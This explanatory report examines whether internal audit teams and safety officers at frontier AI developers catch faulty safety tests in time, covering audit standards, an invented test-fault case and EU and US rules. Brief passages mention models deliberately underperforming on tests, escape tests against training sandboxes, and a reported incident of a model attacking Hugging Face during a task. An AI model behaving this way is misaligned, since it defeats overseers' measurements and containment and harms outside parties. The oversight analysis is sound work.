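# Internal Audit and Safety Officers at AI Developers: Do They Catch Problems in Time?

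## What are internal audit and safety officers supposed to do?

An internal audit team checks whether its organisation's risk controls work. It reports to the board of directors, not to the managers whose work it checks. Most banks and listed companies have one, as do many public bodies. A safety officer at an AI developer is a named person responsible for making sure the company follows its own safety policy or a safety law.

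Both roles matter for AI because the companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, do much of the safety checking themselves. They test a new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They then compare the results with thresholds in a safety framework, a published policy on how the company assesses and limits severe risks. If a test is faulty, or if managers see a bad result and release the model anyway, the public may find out only after the harm is done. It therefore matters a great deal whether someone inside the company notices the problem in time and whether anyone has to listen to their warning.

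### Three jobs that people confuse

| Job | What it examines | A typical question | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal testing team | The model | Can this model break into a protected server? | A measurement |
| Designated safety officer | The company's conduct | Did we run every test our policy requires, and act on the results? | A judgement on compliance |
| Internal audit | The testing, the officer and the controls | Can the board rely on what the other two report? | Assurance |

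In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) define assurance as evidence-backed statements that an organisation's governance, risk management and controls are effective. Assurance is most useful when the person giving it does not run the controls.

Some of the confusion comes from the term "internal audit", which has two uses that Schuett (2023) separates in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. In the loose sense, an audit is internal if the auditor works for the company being audited, so a team that tests its employer's model is doing internal audit. In corporate governance, the term means a specific team, organisationally independent of senior management, that evaluates risk management and reports to the board. A developer could employ two hundred excellent testers without having such a team, and nobody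 would then be responsible for checking whether the testers' measurements are reliable.

### The three lines model

The usual scheme for dividing this work is the three lines model from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which sets international standards for the profession. In the 2020 version, a board answers to the organisation's stakeholders and delegates running the organisation to management. The first two lines are part of management. First-line staff make and deliver the product and are responsible for the risks that come with it. Second-line staff use specialist knowledge of risk to advise, monitor and challenge the first line. Internal audit, the third line, is independent of management and tells the board how well the rest is working.

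One reason to have a third line, even though the second already exists to challenge the first, is that the board is removed from day-to-day events. The IIA's *The Three Lines Model*, an explainer on the scheme, points out that board members typically meet a few times a year and have other jobs. They can ask management whether the controls work, and the answer gives them some confidence, but managers have the most reason to think well of the controls.

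The IIA regards second-line roles as "never fully independent from management, regardless of reporting lines and accountabilities", because their advice and challenge form part of how management decides. This applies even to a chief risk officer with a direct line to the board, which regulators sometimes require. The explainer more bluntly describes second-line staff who set limits and write policy as "in the kitchen making sausages". The same is true of an AI developer's safety officer who helped draft the safety framework, chose its thresholds and advises on each release. Even if the officer is senior and sincere, the board would still need someone else to judge whether the officer's work is good.

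Testing teams are harder to place because the Three Lines Model describes roles rather than departments, and one team can have a mix of roles. Testers who also help train an AI model do first-line work. Testers who work separately and check other people's models look more like the second line. *The Three Lines Intertwined*, an article in the institute's magazine, Internal Auditor, observes that second-line testing groups with mature methods and documentation often resemble audit functions. Their methods are similar, but the testers' findings feed into a decision that managers make, and managers also decide what to test and when the testing has to finish.

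The institute has since replaced the 2020 paper with a statement dated 8 July 2026, according to its *Statements of Position* web page. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, a summary for an accounting firm, says the core structure is the same and the new material mostly expands on accountability, independence and coordination. Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026) agrees that the model has changed little, but objects to a companion paper that lets auditors take part in much of the work that risk functions normally do. Protecht sells risk-management software and the article's author has worked in the second line, so some of this is a dispute over who gets the work. The concern is still sound, because auditors are less credible when they check work they helped to do.

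### What the standards require

The three lines model is only an outline. The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) contain the detailed rules and apply to anyone who provides internal audit services.

To protect independence, the Standards call for the head of audit to report directly to the board, and for the board to authorise their appointment and removal. At least once a year, the head of audit must confirm to the board that the function is still independent, and must disclose any incident that may have compromised it. The board has less control over the head of audit's evaluation and pay. It gives "input", but senior management runs the process. The head of audit also often reports to the chief executive for day-to-day administration.

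Auditors must take on only work for which they have or can acquire the skills. The audit function as a whole must have the skills its charter calls for or obtain them, for instance by hiring outside specialists. At least once a year, the board should discuss whether the function has enough resources, in both numbers and capabilities.

Internal auditors are meant to have unrestricted access to data, records, staff and physical property. The Standards list both refusals and late answers from management as forms of interference. That is sensible, since a late answer can do as much damage as a refusal when a product is about to ship.

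The head of audit reports results to the board and senior management. If the head of audit and senior management disagree about an audit's scope or findings in a way that could hamper internal audit's work, the head of audit must give the board the facts so that it can decide whether to intervene. The board also meets periodically with the head of audit without executives present.

An independent assessor reviews the internal audit function at least every five years. At least one member of the assessment team must be a Certified Internal Auditor. The assessors' experience in the organisation's industry need only be considered, so an AI developer's audit team could pass its review without any assessor who understands how to test a model.

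An obvious weakness is that the most important duties, which the Standards call "essential conditions", fall on boards and executives, whom a professional body cannot command. If a board refuses one, the head of audit must explain the consequences and look for an alternative. If there is none, the head of audit may conclude that the function cannot conform to the Standards, and should then document why and make the document available to the outside assessor. A company can also avoid these duties by having no internal audit function, and the IIA acknowledges that not every organisation is required to have one.

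### Why auditors may not audit their own work

The IIA lists "self-review bias" among the threats to objectivity, because people who review their own work lack critical distance and overlook its mistakes. This can happen even when the reviewer is honest. Someone who believed a ten-second time limit was ample when writing a test will still believe it when rereading the code a year later. Reviewers of their own work also have a personal interest in the result, since a serious finding would count against them.

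The Standards presume that an auditor's objectivity about an activity is impaired if the auditor was responsible for it within the previous 12 months. If the head of audit also runs another area, such as compliance, an independent party from outside the audit function must oversee any audit of that area.

This rule is especially hard to follow in AI, because few people can judge a test for dangerous capabilities, and many of those inside a company who can will have built the tests. Testers who move to audit can wait out the 12 months, but their knowledge ages in the meantime. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models are released roughly every 110 days, which means about three more releases during the wait.

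### Effective challenge

A review needs more than independence to be useful. US bank supervisors use the term "effective challenge" for review that leads to changes. The term comes from SR 11-7, a letter on model risk that the Federal Reserve issued in April 2011. Model risk is the danger that a bank loses money because a statistical model is wrong or someone misuses it. SR 11-7 tied effective challenge to the challenger's incentives, competence and influence.

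The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, a letter of 17 April 2026, supersedes SR 11-7. The attached *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the concept, describing critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate a model's risk and bring about appropriate changes. They need to know enough to criticise the model, be independent enough to stay objective, and have enough standing in the organisation to get the change made.

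AI developers cannot use the new guidance directly as a rule, because it addresses banks, sets no enforceable standards, and excludes generative and agentic AI as too novel and fast-moving. The agencies also write that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review rather than on how the bank organises its risk function, which fits poorly with the auditors' concern for structure. The agencies are partly right, since a rigorous reviewer can find an error from any position in the organisation, but what happens after that depends much more on the reviewer's position.

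### One faulty test, three lines

Tarn, an invented developer, plans to release a model on Thursday. Tarn's safety framework requires extra safeguards for any model that solves more than 50 of 100 hacking exercises. On Monday the testing team reports that the model solved 14.

The score is wrong. The test environment cuts off any command after ten seconds, and the scanning tool that most of the exercises require takes about a minute. The model starts a scan, gets cut off, tries something else and fails. With a sensible time limit it would have solved 61.

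The testing team has the best chance of noticing the problem. A tester would probably spot it by reading twenty of the failed runs, since the same timeout message appears in dozens of them, or by checking whether a human expert could solve an exercise in that environment. The team should tell the safety officer and the staff who trained the model. It cannot stop the release, but it can withdraw the score. If it does, Tarn will not have run the test its own policy requires.

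The training staff, who are the first line and own the risk, might also find 14 surprising, because they have watched the model do harder things. But they want to ship on Thursday, and a low score makes that easier. If the fault had raised the score to 80, someone would have traced it by Tuesday. People are much less likely to investigate errors that make a model look safe, which is a large part of the case for paying someone to look for them.

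The safety officer, in the second line, receives a two-page summary. An officer who checks only that the test took place and that 14 is below 50 will sign, and will have fully complied with the policy. A better-equipped officer remembers that the previous, weaker model scored 22 and asks for the transcripts. That officer can halt the release by refusing to sign, provided Tarn's rules require the officer's signature. If the officer only advises, the chief executive decides, and the officer needs a way to reach the board if the chief executive dismisses the objection.

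Internal audit is probably not involved this week, and it would not normally rerun the test. The Federal Reserve says that audit at banks generally does not duplicate validation, but evaluates whether the practices are rigorous. Audit's main chance to help came months earlier, when an auditor sampling past test runs could have found that no procedure at Tarn requires anyone to look for setup faults behind a low score, and could have reported the gap to management and the board. A later audit could confirm that Tarn had closed it. Audit is better placed to catch a type of error than a particular instance of it, and to do so in time it must examine the process before the instance that matters occurs.

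If an auditor does hear about the timeouts on Wednesday, they should tell the officer and the head of audit, who can go straight to the board. The auditor should not cancel the launch, because that is a management decision, and an auditor who makes it can no longer give independent assurance about it. Only the chief executive, the board and, if Tarn's rules allow it, the officer can stop Thursday's release.

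### Four conditions

To be effective, internal audit and safety officers need expertise, authority and independence, all of which are in the bank supervisors' definition. Independence depends largely on the reporting line, meaning whom they answer to and who sets their pay, budget and tenure. They also need enough staff, a condition added by the audit standards, because reviewers with every other quality can still lack the time to do the work.

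At Tarn, the model gets released if any one of the four is missing. An officer with a veto but no staff signs the summary because nobody has had time to read the transcripts. An auditor who can report privately to the board and see all the logs, but lacks expertise, mistakes the timeout messages for ordinary failures. A tester who understands the fault but lacks authority writes a memo, and the launch goes ahead while people are still reading it. The effect of a bad reporting line is more gradual. An officer whose bonus and budget depend on the executive who promised a Thursday release may have the staff, knowledge and formal power to object, but may do so less often after the first time.

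Strength in one condition can sometimes fix weakness in another. A head of audit with real access to the board can tell it that the team is too small or does not understand the models, and the board can pay for more staff or outside specialists. These fixes take months, so just before a release the company has only the people, knowledge and powers already in place.

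## What would internal audit check at an AI developer, and how quickly?

At Tarn, internal audit's best chance to help came months before the faulty test. Whether an audit team at a real developer would get such a chance depends on what it examines, what the developer lets it see and how often it looks.

### The case for an audit function

Schuett was among the first to argue for internal audit at AI developers, in a paper published in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2024. The benefit he discusses in most detail is that auditors could find risk controls that do not work.

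Schuett's main example is testing for dangerous abilities, which can mislead a company in several ways. The company may never test for some ability, so auditors would look at how it chooses its tests and ask what other developers run. Lab results may not predict well how the model behaves when customers use it. Schuett suggests that auditors try to predict later test results from earlier ones, which would help decision-makers judge how far to trust a score. The people who build a model often test it too, and they want to release it, so auditors could sit in on discussions of the results and challenge biased interpretations. A model might also one day deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Auditors with enough technical skill could run their own experiments to look for it.

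Some of these ideas suit an auditor better than others. Reviewing how a company picks its tests is ordinary audit work, but arguing about a result in the meeting where managers interpret it is much closer to the second line's job. An auditor who joins that argument is badly placed to tell the board later how well the company interprets its results.

Schuett also wants auditors to check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. The frameworks he discusses commit companies to pausing if their safeguards are too weak for what a model can do. A pause would be extremely expensive, so everyone involved has a strong incentive to decide that the safeguards are adequate. Auditors could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether the company takes its commitments seriously or complies only superficially.

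Another benefit of internal audit is a better-informed board. Schuett uses OpenAI as a cautionary example. In November 2023, its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly because directors felt he had withheld important information. Schuett admits that it is hard to tell what an audit function would have changed.

Finally, internal audit could take reports from whistleblowers. An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous may fear the research lead who wants to release it. Auditors do not answer to that lead, and the engineer can show them confidential material without leaking it because they work for the company. Schuett acknowledges that this is not a typical role for internal audit.

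He concedes three limits. Internal audit annoys people and delays decisions. Senior managers find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent. And its success depends on whether the people hired are able and willing to find faults. He argues that companies can manage these problems, for example by using outside auditors to check internal auditors who have come under management's influence, and that the problems do not outweigh the benefits.

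That conclusion is a judgement, because none of the leading developers seemed to have an internal audit function for Schuett to study when he wrote. He calls for empirical research once one does. His most persuasive argument is the more modest one that some weak controls will go unnoticed if nobody at a company has the job of looking for them.

### What to audit

Schuett did not settle how a developer should set up internal audit. Gomez and colleagues address this, partly to help companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks them to assign responsibility for assurance. They sort possible audit subjects into three layers and rate each one. The sample tests below are adapted from their appendix.

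| Layer | A sample test | How fast the assurance goes stale | Cost | Friction with releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model: its abilities, and the filters on its output | Did the testers try hard enough to draw out the model's dangerous abilities? | High | High | High |
| System: access controls, monitoring, incident response | When the company blocked an attack, which controls worked, and how well? | Medium | Medium | Medium |
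| Governance: who decides, and on what information | Did any release go ahead despite a documented, unresolved safety concern? | Low | Low | Low |
| All three together | All of the above | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are the team's judgements, not measurements, but the reasons behind them are plausible. An audit of a model goes out of date quickly because people keep finding new jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and the next model may behave differently. Rules about who can approve a release might stay the same for years.

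Being cheap and having lasting results does not make governance audits the best value, because a company can have excellent committees and broken controls. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, the credit-reporting company, which had a huge data breach in 2017. Equifax had risk registers and incident policies but still failed to patch vulnerabilities it knew about. System audits are limited too, since they can establish whether the company would notice a jailbreak but not how often jailbreaks succeed. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for audits by outsiders, is similarly broad, covering companies' internal use of models and how they make safety decisions.

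Gomez and colleagues turn the layers into a work plan by starting with a harm and tracing how it could happen. Suppose a criminal uses a model to carry out a major cyberattack. The developer could have prevented or limited the damage by measuring the model's hacking ability correctly, deciding against release, blocking the harmful output, spotting the misuse in its logs, or containing the incident quickly. An auditor can examine each of these controls, and some, such as incident response, also protect against many other harms.

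The auditor checks whether each control would work if staff followed it, and then whether they do follow it. The team's illustrative plan sets aside 100 days for the tests of hacking ability, 100 for the output filters and 80 for incident response.

They also describe a hypothetical audit finding. A company's incident logs keep too little of the conversation for investigators to work out what happened, because routine deletion removes key data first. The auditors recommend keeping flagged sessions for longer, perhaps 90 days, and name someone to make the change by a set date. No test of the model would reveal this problem, and staff might not discover it until they needed the logs.

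### Who does the work, and whether they have the skill

A developer can employ its own auditors, outsource the work entirely to another firm, or combine the two. Its own employees learn how the company works in practice, and sensitive material stays inside the company, but outsiders may doubt that the company can audit itself impartially. An outside firm brings established methods and looks more independent. However, it must either take sensitive information out of the company or work without it, and if it also sells consulting to the developer, it has a reason to avoid displeasing its client.

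Gomez and colleagues prefer the mixed arrangement, known as co-sourcing, in which a permanent head of audit is responsible for the audit plan and brings in specialists for particular jobs. A developer with no auditors could begin with an outside firm while it recruits. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced its internal audit completely in 2018, then moved to co-sourcing, and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024.

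Co-sourcing is also the main reply to the serious objection that auditors do not understand machine learning. Schuett finds that few candidates have expertise in both AI and audit. He also observes that audit methods for frontier AI do not yet exist and could quickly become outdated once they do. He proposes training auditors in AI or AI governance experts in audit, and preferably both.

The shortage matters less for checks on systems and governance than for checks on model tests. Auditors at banks and software companies already have the skills to check who can log in to a server, or whether a committee saw a dissenting memo, but judging whether a tester drew out a model's full hacking ability takes different skills. An audit team could start useful work on systems and governance straight away, but should not give the board any assurance about the model tests until it has found someone who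 can read the transcripts. Otherwise it would repeat the mistake of the auditor at Tarn who took timeout messages for ordinary failures.

Schuett adds that AI tools could make auditors more capable, as they already do in other industries. The tools could help auditors read thousands of test runs. But an auditor at Anthropic who used Claude for this would be relying on the company's own product to check the company's tests of that product, and would need to verify a sample by hand.

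### What auditors need to see

The IIA expects auditors to have unrestricted access, but AI developers have an unusually good reason to hesitate. A trained model is a set of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Detailed descriptions of a company's defences would also help an attacker get round them. Each additional person with access is someone a spy could bribe or whose account a hacker could steal.

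Much audit work does not require the most dangerous material. Gomez and colleagues, borrowing a classification from research on outside reviews, distinguish four kinds of information:

- **Structural:** organisation charts, board minutes and policies, which show what the company intends.
- **Procedural:** written procedures and system documentation, which show whether a control's design makes sense.
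- **Operational:** interviews and incident records, which show what staff actually do.
- **Technical:** weights, logs, code and test results, which show how the model and the systems around it behave.

An auditor who can see only some of this can still reach a conclusion, but a weaker one. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed how OpenAI had tested gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI planned to publish, and made recommendations without access to the weights. A review of that kind can find a badly designed test but cannot confirm that staff ran the test as described. At Tarn, an auditor could have learned from the written procedures that nobody was required to look for setup faults, but would have needed the logs to learn that a fault had occurred.

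Under audit standards, an auditor with enough evidence can give "reasonable assurance", while one with less can give only "limited assurance" and should explain what was missing. A board can restrict its auditors' access, provided it understands that the resulting opinion will be weaker.

A company can let auditors examine sensitive material without giving them copies. Generalists can work from policies and minutes, while a few technical auditors see the rest in a clean room, an isolated computing environment with no outside connection and no way to copy data out. The company records everything they do there. It can also limit how long access lasts and how many queries an auditor makes. OpenAI did this when Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined the internal reasoning of two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini.

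OpenAI went further in November 2026, when it announced agreements that give Apollo, METR and two other outside evaluators access to unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the evaluation, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If a developer can manage the risk of giving outsiders this access, it is hard to argue that it can't do the same for internal auditors, who are its own employees and work under its security rules.

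Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Apollo, an outside evaluator, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, and that OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information from the published reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. He considers the arrangement a good start that falls short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. Internal audit would avoid at least the redactions, because its reports go to the board, which is entitled to read confidential material.

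### How long a failure would last

Auditors traditionally follow a yearly plan, reviewing high-risk areas about once a year and low-risk areas every two or three years. To apply this to an AI developer, suppose a control stops working at a random moment, audits of it begin every T days, and the next audit finds the fault.

A control is equally likely to fail at any point in the T days between audits, so a fault waits an average of T/2 days for the next one. The auditors then need time to do the work and report it. Gomez and colleagues estimate that a rapid review, which gives only limited assurance, takes six to eight weeks, so assuming seven weeks, or 49 days, for a full audit is generous to the auditors.

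| | Yearly audits | Quarterly audits |
|---|---|---|
| Mean wait until the next audit (T/2) | 183 days | 46 days |
| Doing and reporting the audit | 49 days | 49 days |
| Mean time from failure to report | 232 days | 95 days |

How bad this is depends on how many models the company releases in the meantime. Anthropic is a convenient example because it publishes its launch dates. Its *Release notes* (2026) list Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February, Opus 4.7 on 16 April, Opus 4.8 on 28 May, Fable 5 on 9 June, Opus 5 on 24 July and Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September, according to the date on Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic unveils Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 ahead of potential IPO*.

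That makes eight launches in 277 days, with a mean gap of about 40 days. The shortest gap was 12 days and the longest was 70. The count leaves out the mid-range Sonnet models and the restricted Mythos versions. Including the two Sonnet launches in that period reduces the mean gap to 31 days.

With yearly audits, Anthropic would release about six major models between a control failing and the board hearing about it, compared with two or three with quarterly audits. At the older estimate of 110 days between major releases, which Gomez and colleagues cite, it would have released about two with yearly audits and fewer than one with quarterly audits. At the 2026 pace, even an audit that began on the day of the failure would usually report after the next launch.

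The arithmetic so far assumes that every audit finds the fault, but auditors miss things. If each audit has a probability p of finding it, independently of the others, the mean time to a report becomes T(1/p − 1/2) plus the 49 days. If p is one half, that mean is 597 days with yearly audits and 186 days with quarterly ones. Real delays are probably longer, because an auditor who overlooks a fault once is likely to overlook it again for the same reason.

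Periodic audits therefore cannot protect the next release. They are useful mainly against faults that would otherwise persist across releases, such as Tarn's lack of a procedure for low scores.

Auditing four times a year would shorten the exposure considerably, but it is rare even in high-risk industries. If the 100 days in the sample plan are days of one auditor's time, quarterly audits of hacking tests alone would take 400 days a year, or nearly two full-time auditors. They would also take up testers' time, since the testers have to answer the auditors' questions. Gomez and colleagues reserve quarterly audits for the highest-risk areas and for after serious incidents.

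A company can instead hold unscheduled reviews after events that make controls more likely to fail, such as a reorganisation, a new training method or an incident. This removes most of the T/2 wait when something visibly changes. It would not help with a fault like Tarn's, where the result looked unremarkable and nobody had any reason to call the auditors. Updating the audit plan every few months is an easier improvement, because it mostly takes the head of audit's time.

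### Continuous auditing

Automation could shorten the wait much more. In continuous auditing, software tests a control all the time or at very short intervals and alerts someone when it fails.

One control that suits this approach is the rule that a company should release the same model it tested. Software can compute a digital fingerprint of the tested version and compare it every night with the fingerprint of the version customers are using. T is then one day, so the mean wait is half a day. If someone takes a week to investigate the alert, the total is about seven and a half days, shorter than any gap between Anthropic's launches.

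Gomez and colleagues recommend the method mainly for system controls, such as logging and access rights, where a program can detect a failure. It also spares staff from repeated requests for documents. But a program cannot detect that an executive pressured a tester, and it checks only for problems that someone anticipated. Tarn could have run a nightly check for timeout messages, but only if someone had already suspected that timeouts were distorting the scores.

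Monitoring software requires engineers to build and maintain it, as well as skills that audit teams often lack. It also creates a large new store of sensitive data to protect, and it reduces the auditors' independence. If the company's engineers build the software, the auditors' evidence depends on the people they are checking. If the auditors build it, managers may come to rely on its alerts to run the business. The software is then part of the company's controls, and the auditors cannot assess those controls without reviewing their own work. Either way, someone has to check the software itself, which Gomez and colleagues describe as a potential "infinite regress".

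The chain of checks on checks can stop at a reasonable point if managers run the continuous tests and auditors periodically check that those tests work. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes tests that would suit this division of work, in which teams of the company's strongest models continuously try to get out of its closed training systems and reach the live internet. Management is testing its own controls here, so this does not count as internal audit. An auditor could have someone open a small, harmless gap in the defences, then see whether the tests find it, how long they take, and who hears about it.

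### Would audit slow development?

Internal audit would delay releases at least sometimes. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods. If the board had then ordered OpenAI to improve those methods and repeat the assessment, that could have delayed the release by further weeks or months.

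Schuett replies that such a delay would benefit society and perhaps the company too. He points out that Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The example shows that a rushed launch can be expensive, but internal auditors do not check a chatbot's answers before a demonstration, so there is little reason to think they would have prevented Bard's mistakes.

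Events at OpenAI in 2026 better support his reply. In July one of its models, while trying to complete a task, attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced work, and its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, was still on hold in mid-August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. By November OpenAI openly accepted that its stricter safety requirements slow its releases. These events show that the delays audit causes should be weighed against the delays failures cause, and that a developer under commercial pressure can decide some delay is worth it. They don't prove that an audit would have prevented the incident.

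The delay depends on the kind of audit. An audit of the model itself can hold up a launch directly, because the company may have to repeat its tests. Reviews of systems and governance mostly happen outside the release process. Their main burden falls on the safety staff, who may have to explain last month's tests to an auditor while running this month's. With launches 40 days apart, the staff have no quiet period for this work. Auditors can reduce the burden by working from records and by sampling several past releases at once, instead of joining the people who must approve the next one.

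## What do laws and codes require of developers?

As of late 2026, no law written for AI developers clearly prevents them from going without internal audit if they find it too slow or expensive. A voluntary EU code comes closest to requiring it, while laws in California and New York leave internal organisation almost entirely to the company. An older EU law on online platforms, which now covers ChatGPT, has the strictest rules about the people who check compliance.

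### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", roughly the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. These companies must assess and reduce the risk, report serious incidents and keep their models secure, but the Act does not specify whom to appoint. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, goes into more detail. Signing is voluntary, and companies can demonstrate compliance in other ways, as the Future of Life Institute explains in its *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission's (2025) list of signatories includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI but not Meta.

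Commitment 8 of the code, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, is close to a three lines model for AI developers. The executives in charge of research or products own the risks their models create. At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the management of those risks. This executive must not also run research or product development. A board committee or another independent body oversees the whole process. Someone, such as a chief audit executive, a head of internal audit or a sub-committee, must give that body assurance that the process is adequate, with support from "an internal audit function, or equivalent".

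A signatory that does all this is presumed to have met the measure, but it can organise itself differently. The underlying duty is only to define the four responsibilities clearly and divide them in a way that suits the company, and it includes internal audit only "if available". A developer could argue that a board sub-committee that commissions outside reviews would do just as well.

The code is weaker on independence. It bars the monitoring executive, but not the person who gives assurance, from running research, and it has no equivalent of the auditors' 12-month rule. It also does not specify who appoints, pays and can dismiss the person who gives assurance. A measure on risk culture mentions incentives and independence, but only as examples of what a healthy culture looks like.

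Management bodies must oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power. The amounts must be "appropriate" to the risk, but Commitment 8 sets no minimum. It makes sense to list computing power, since testers who cannot run a model for long enough will underestimate it. Before releasing a model, a signatory must also write a report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, describing the access and resources its internal testers had. Officials can then at least compare one company with another.

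The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. At Tarn, 47 of the 100 hacking exercises failed only because of the time limit, so five random transcripts would have included at least one of those 47 about 96% of the time. But officials would probably have seen it too late, because a signatory can deliver the report on the day of release. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can deliver an interim version then and the full one up to 15 business days later. The rule would help most if someone at Tarn read the samples before sending them.

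Signatories to the code must check every 12 months whether they are following their own safety framework, or sooner if they have reason to think something is badly wrong. A serious incident or a near miss can trigger an early check. The code does not require whoever does the check to be independent.

The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office can fine a developer for breaching the Act, but not for breaching the code. To fine a developer that has no internal audit, it would have to show that the company had failed in one of the Act's duties, such as assessing systemic risk, which is much harder than showing that the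 audit function is missing.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models, and another covered copyright and training data. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous reporting tool for engineers, contractors and compliance staff. The tool could matter more to a safety officer than the fines do, because an officer can now take an objection outside the company if the chief executive has dismissed it.

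### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. Among other things, the framework must describe the company's internal governance practices for making sure that staff carry out the rest of it (DLA Piper, 2025). The law does not define those practices, so an audit team would qualify, and a committee that meets twice a year probably would too.

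*California SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to provide an internal channel through which staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents can anonymously report serious dangers or breaches of the law. The developer must update the person who made the report every month on the investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director accused in the report.

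If the fault at Tarn were serious enough to qualify, a tester could therefore warn the board without the chief executive's help, but the warning might arrive three months after Thursday's release. Staff who suffer retaliation can sue, and once they make an initial case the burden of proof shifts to the developer, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*.

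New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025, then signed amendments in March 2026 that replaced its substance. The original version required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended text, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, instead requires a large developer to give the state three contacts, who need no seniority, staff or authority. At least one must be responsible for receiving official inquiries. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the final law also omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. The law's requirements for internal organisation go little further than California's phrase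 about governance practices.

New York could still add requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes broad rulemaking powers for the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's banks. An office in the department may consider additional reporting and publication requirements. It could perhaps make developers disclose who is responsible for safety, but a rule requiring them to create a protected post would be hard to justify under that power.

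In both states, the attorney general can seek penalties from a large developer that breaks its own framework. This could help a safety officer a great deal, because if the framework requires the officer's signature before a release, a release without it breaks the law. But the company writes the framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A cautious lawyer might also advise the company to promise less from the start.

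The penalties are also small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company that just meets the $500 million threshold. New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

### The stricter rule for online platforms

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Article 41 requires each of them to have a compliance function that is independent of its operations and has sufficient authority, stature and resources. An independent senior manager must head the function, and the company must give regulators that person's name. According to the rules reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, the head reports directly to the company's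 management body, can warn it about risks, and cannot be removed without its approval.

These duties are mandatory, with no alternative arrangements allowed. However, a management body can include the executives whom the head of compliance needs to challenge, while the EU code assigns assurance to the supervisory side of the board or another independent body. Requiring the board's approval to dismiss the head of compliance offers no protection if the chief executive dominates the board. Article 41 also does not require internal audit, because the head of compliance is a second-line role.

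ChatGPT now falls under this rule. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated it a very large online search engine, making it the first generative AI service in the top tier, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*. The firm gives January 2027 as OpenAI's deadline to comply, while PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gives the end of December.

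OpenAI will then need a protected head of compliance for ChatGPT. That person will oversee the risks the service creates in the EU, such as illegal content and harm to minors, but not the testing of an unreleased model for hacking ability. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect many questions about the designation to stay open while the Commission works out how to supervise the service. As currently worded, the law will protect the person who oversees ChatGPT's risks as a search engine better than the person who judges whether OpenAI's next model could help someone build a weapon.

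| | EU code, Commitment 8 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Digital Services Act, Article 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named person | An executive to monitor risk; a "relevant party" for assurance | None | Three contacts | Head of compliance |
| Independence | Monitoring executive may not run research or products | No rule | No rule | Separate from operations |
| Resources | Staff, money, information and computing power, as appropriate | No rule | No rule | Sufficient for the task |
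| Access to the board | Assurance goes to the board or another independent body | Quarterly sharing of staff reports | No rule | Direct reporting to the management body |
| Protection from dismissal | No specific rule | Ban on retaliation against safety staff who report | No rule | Management body must approve removal |
| Maximum penalty | None under the code; 3% of turnover or €15 million under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 6% of turnover |

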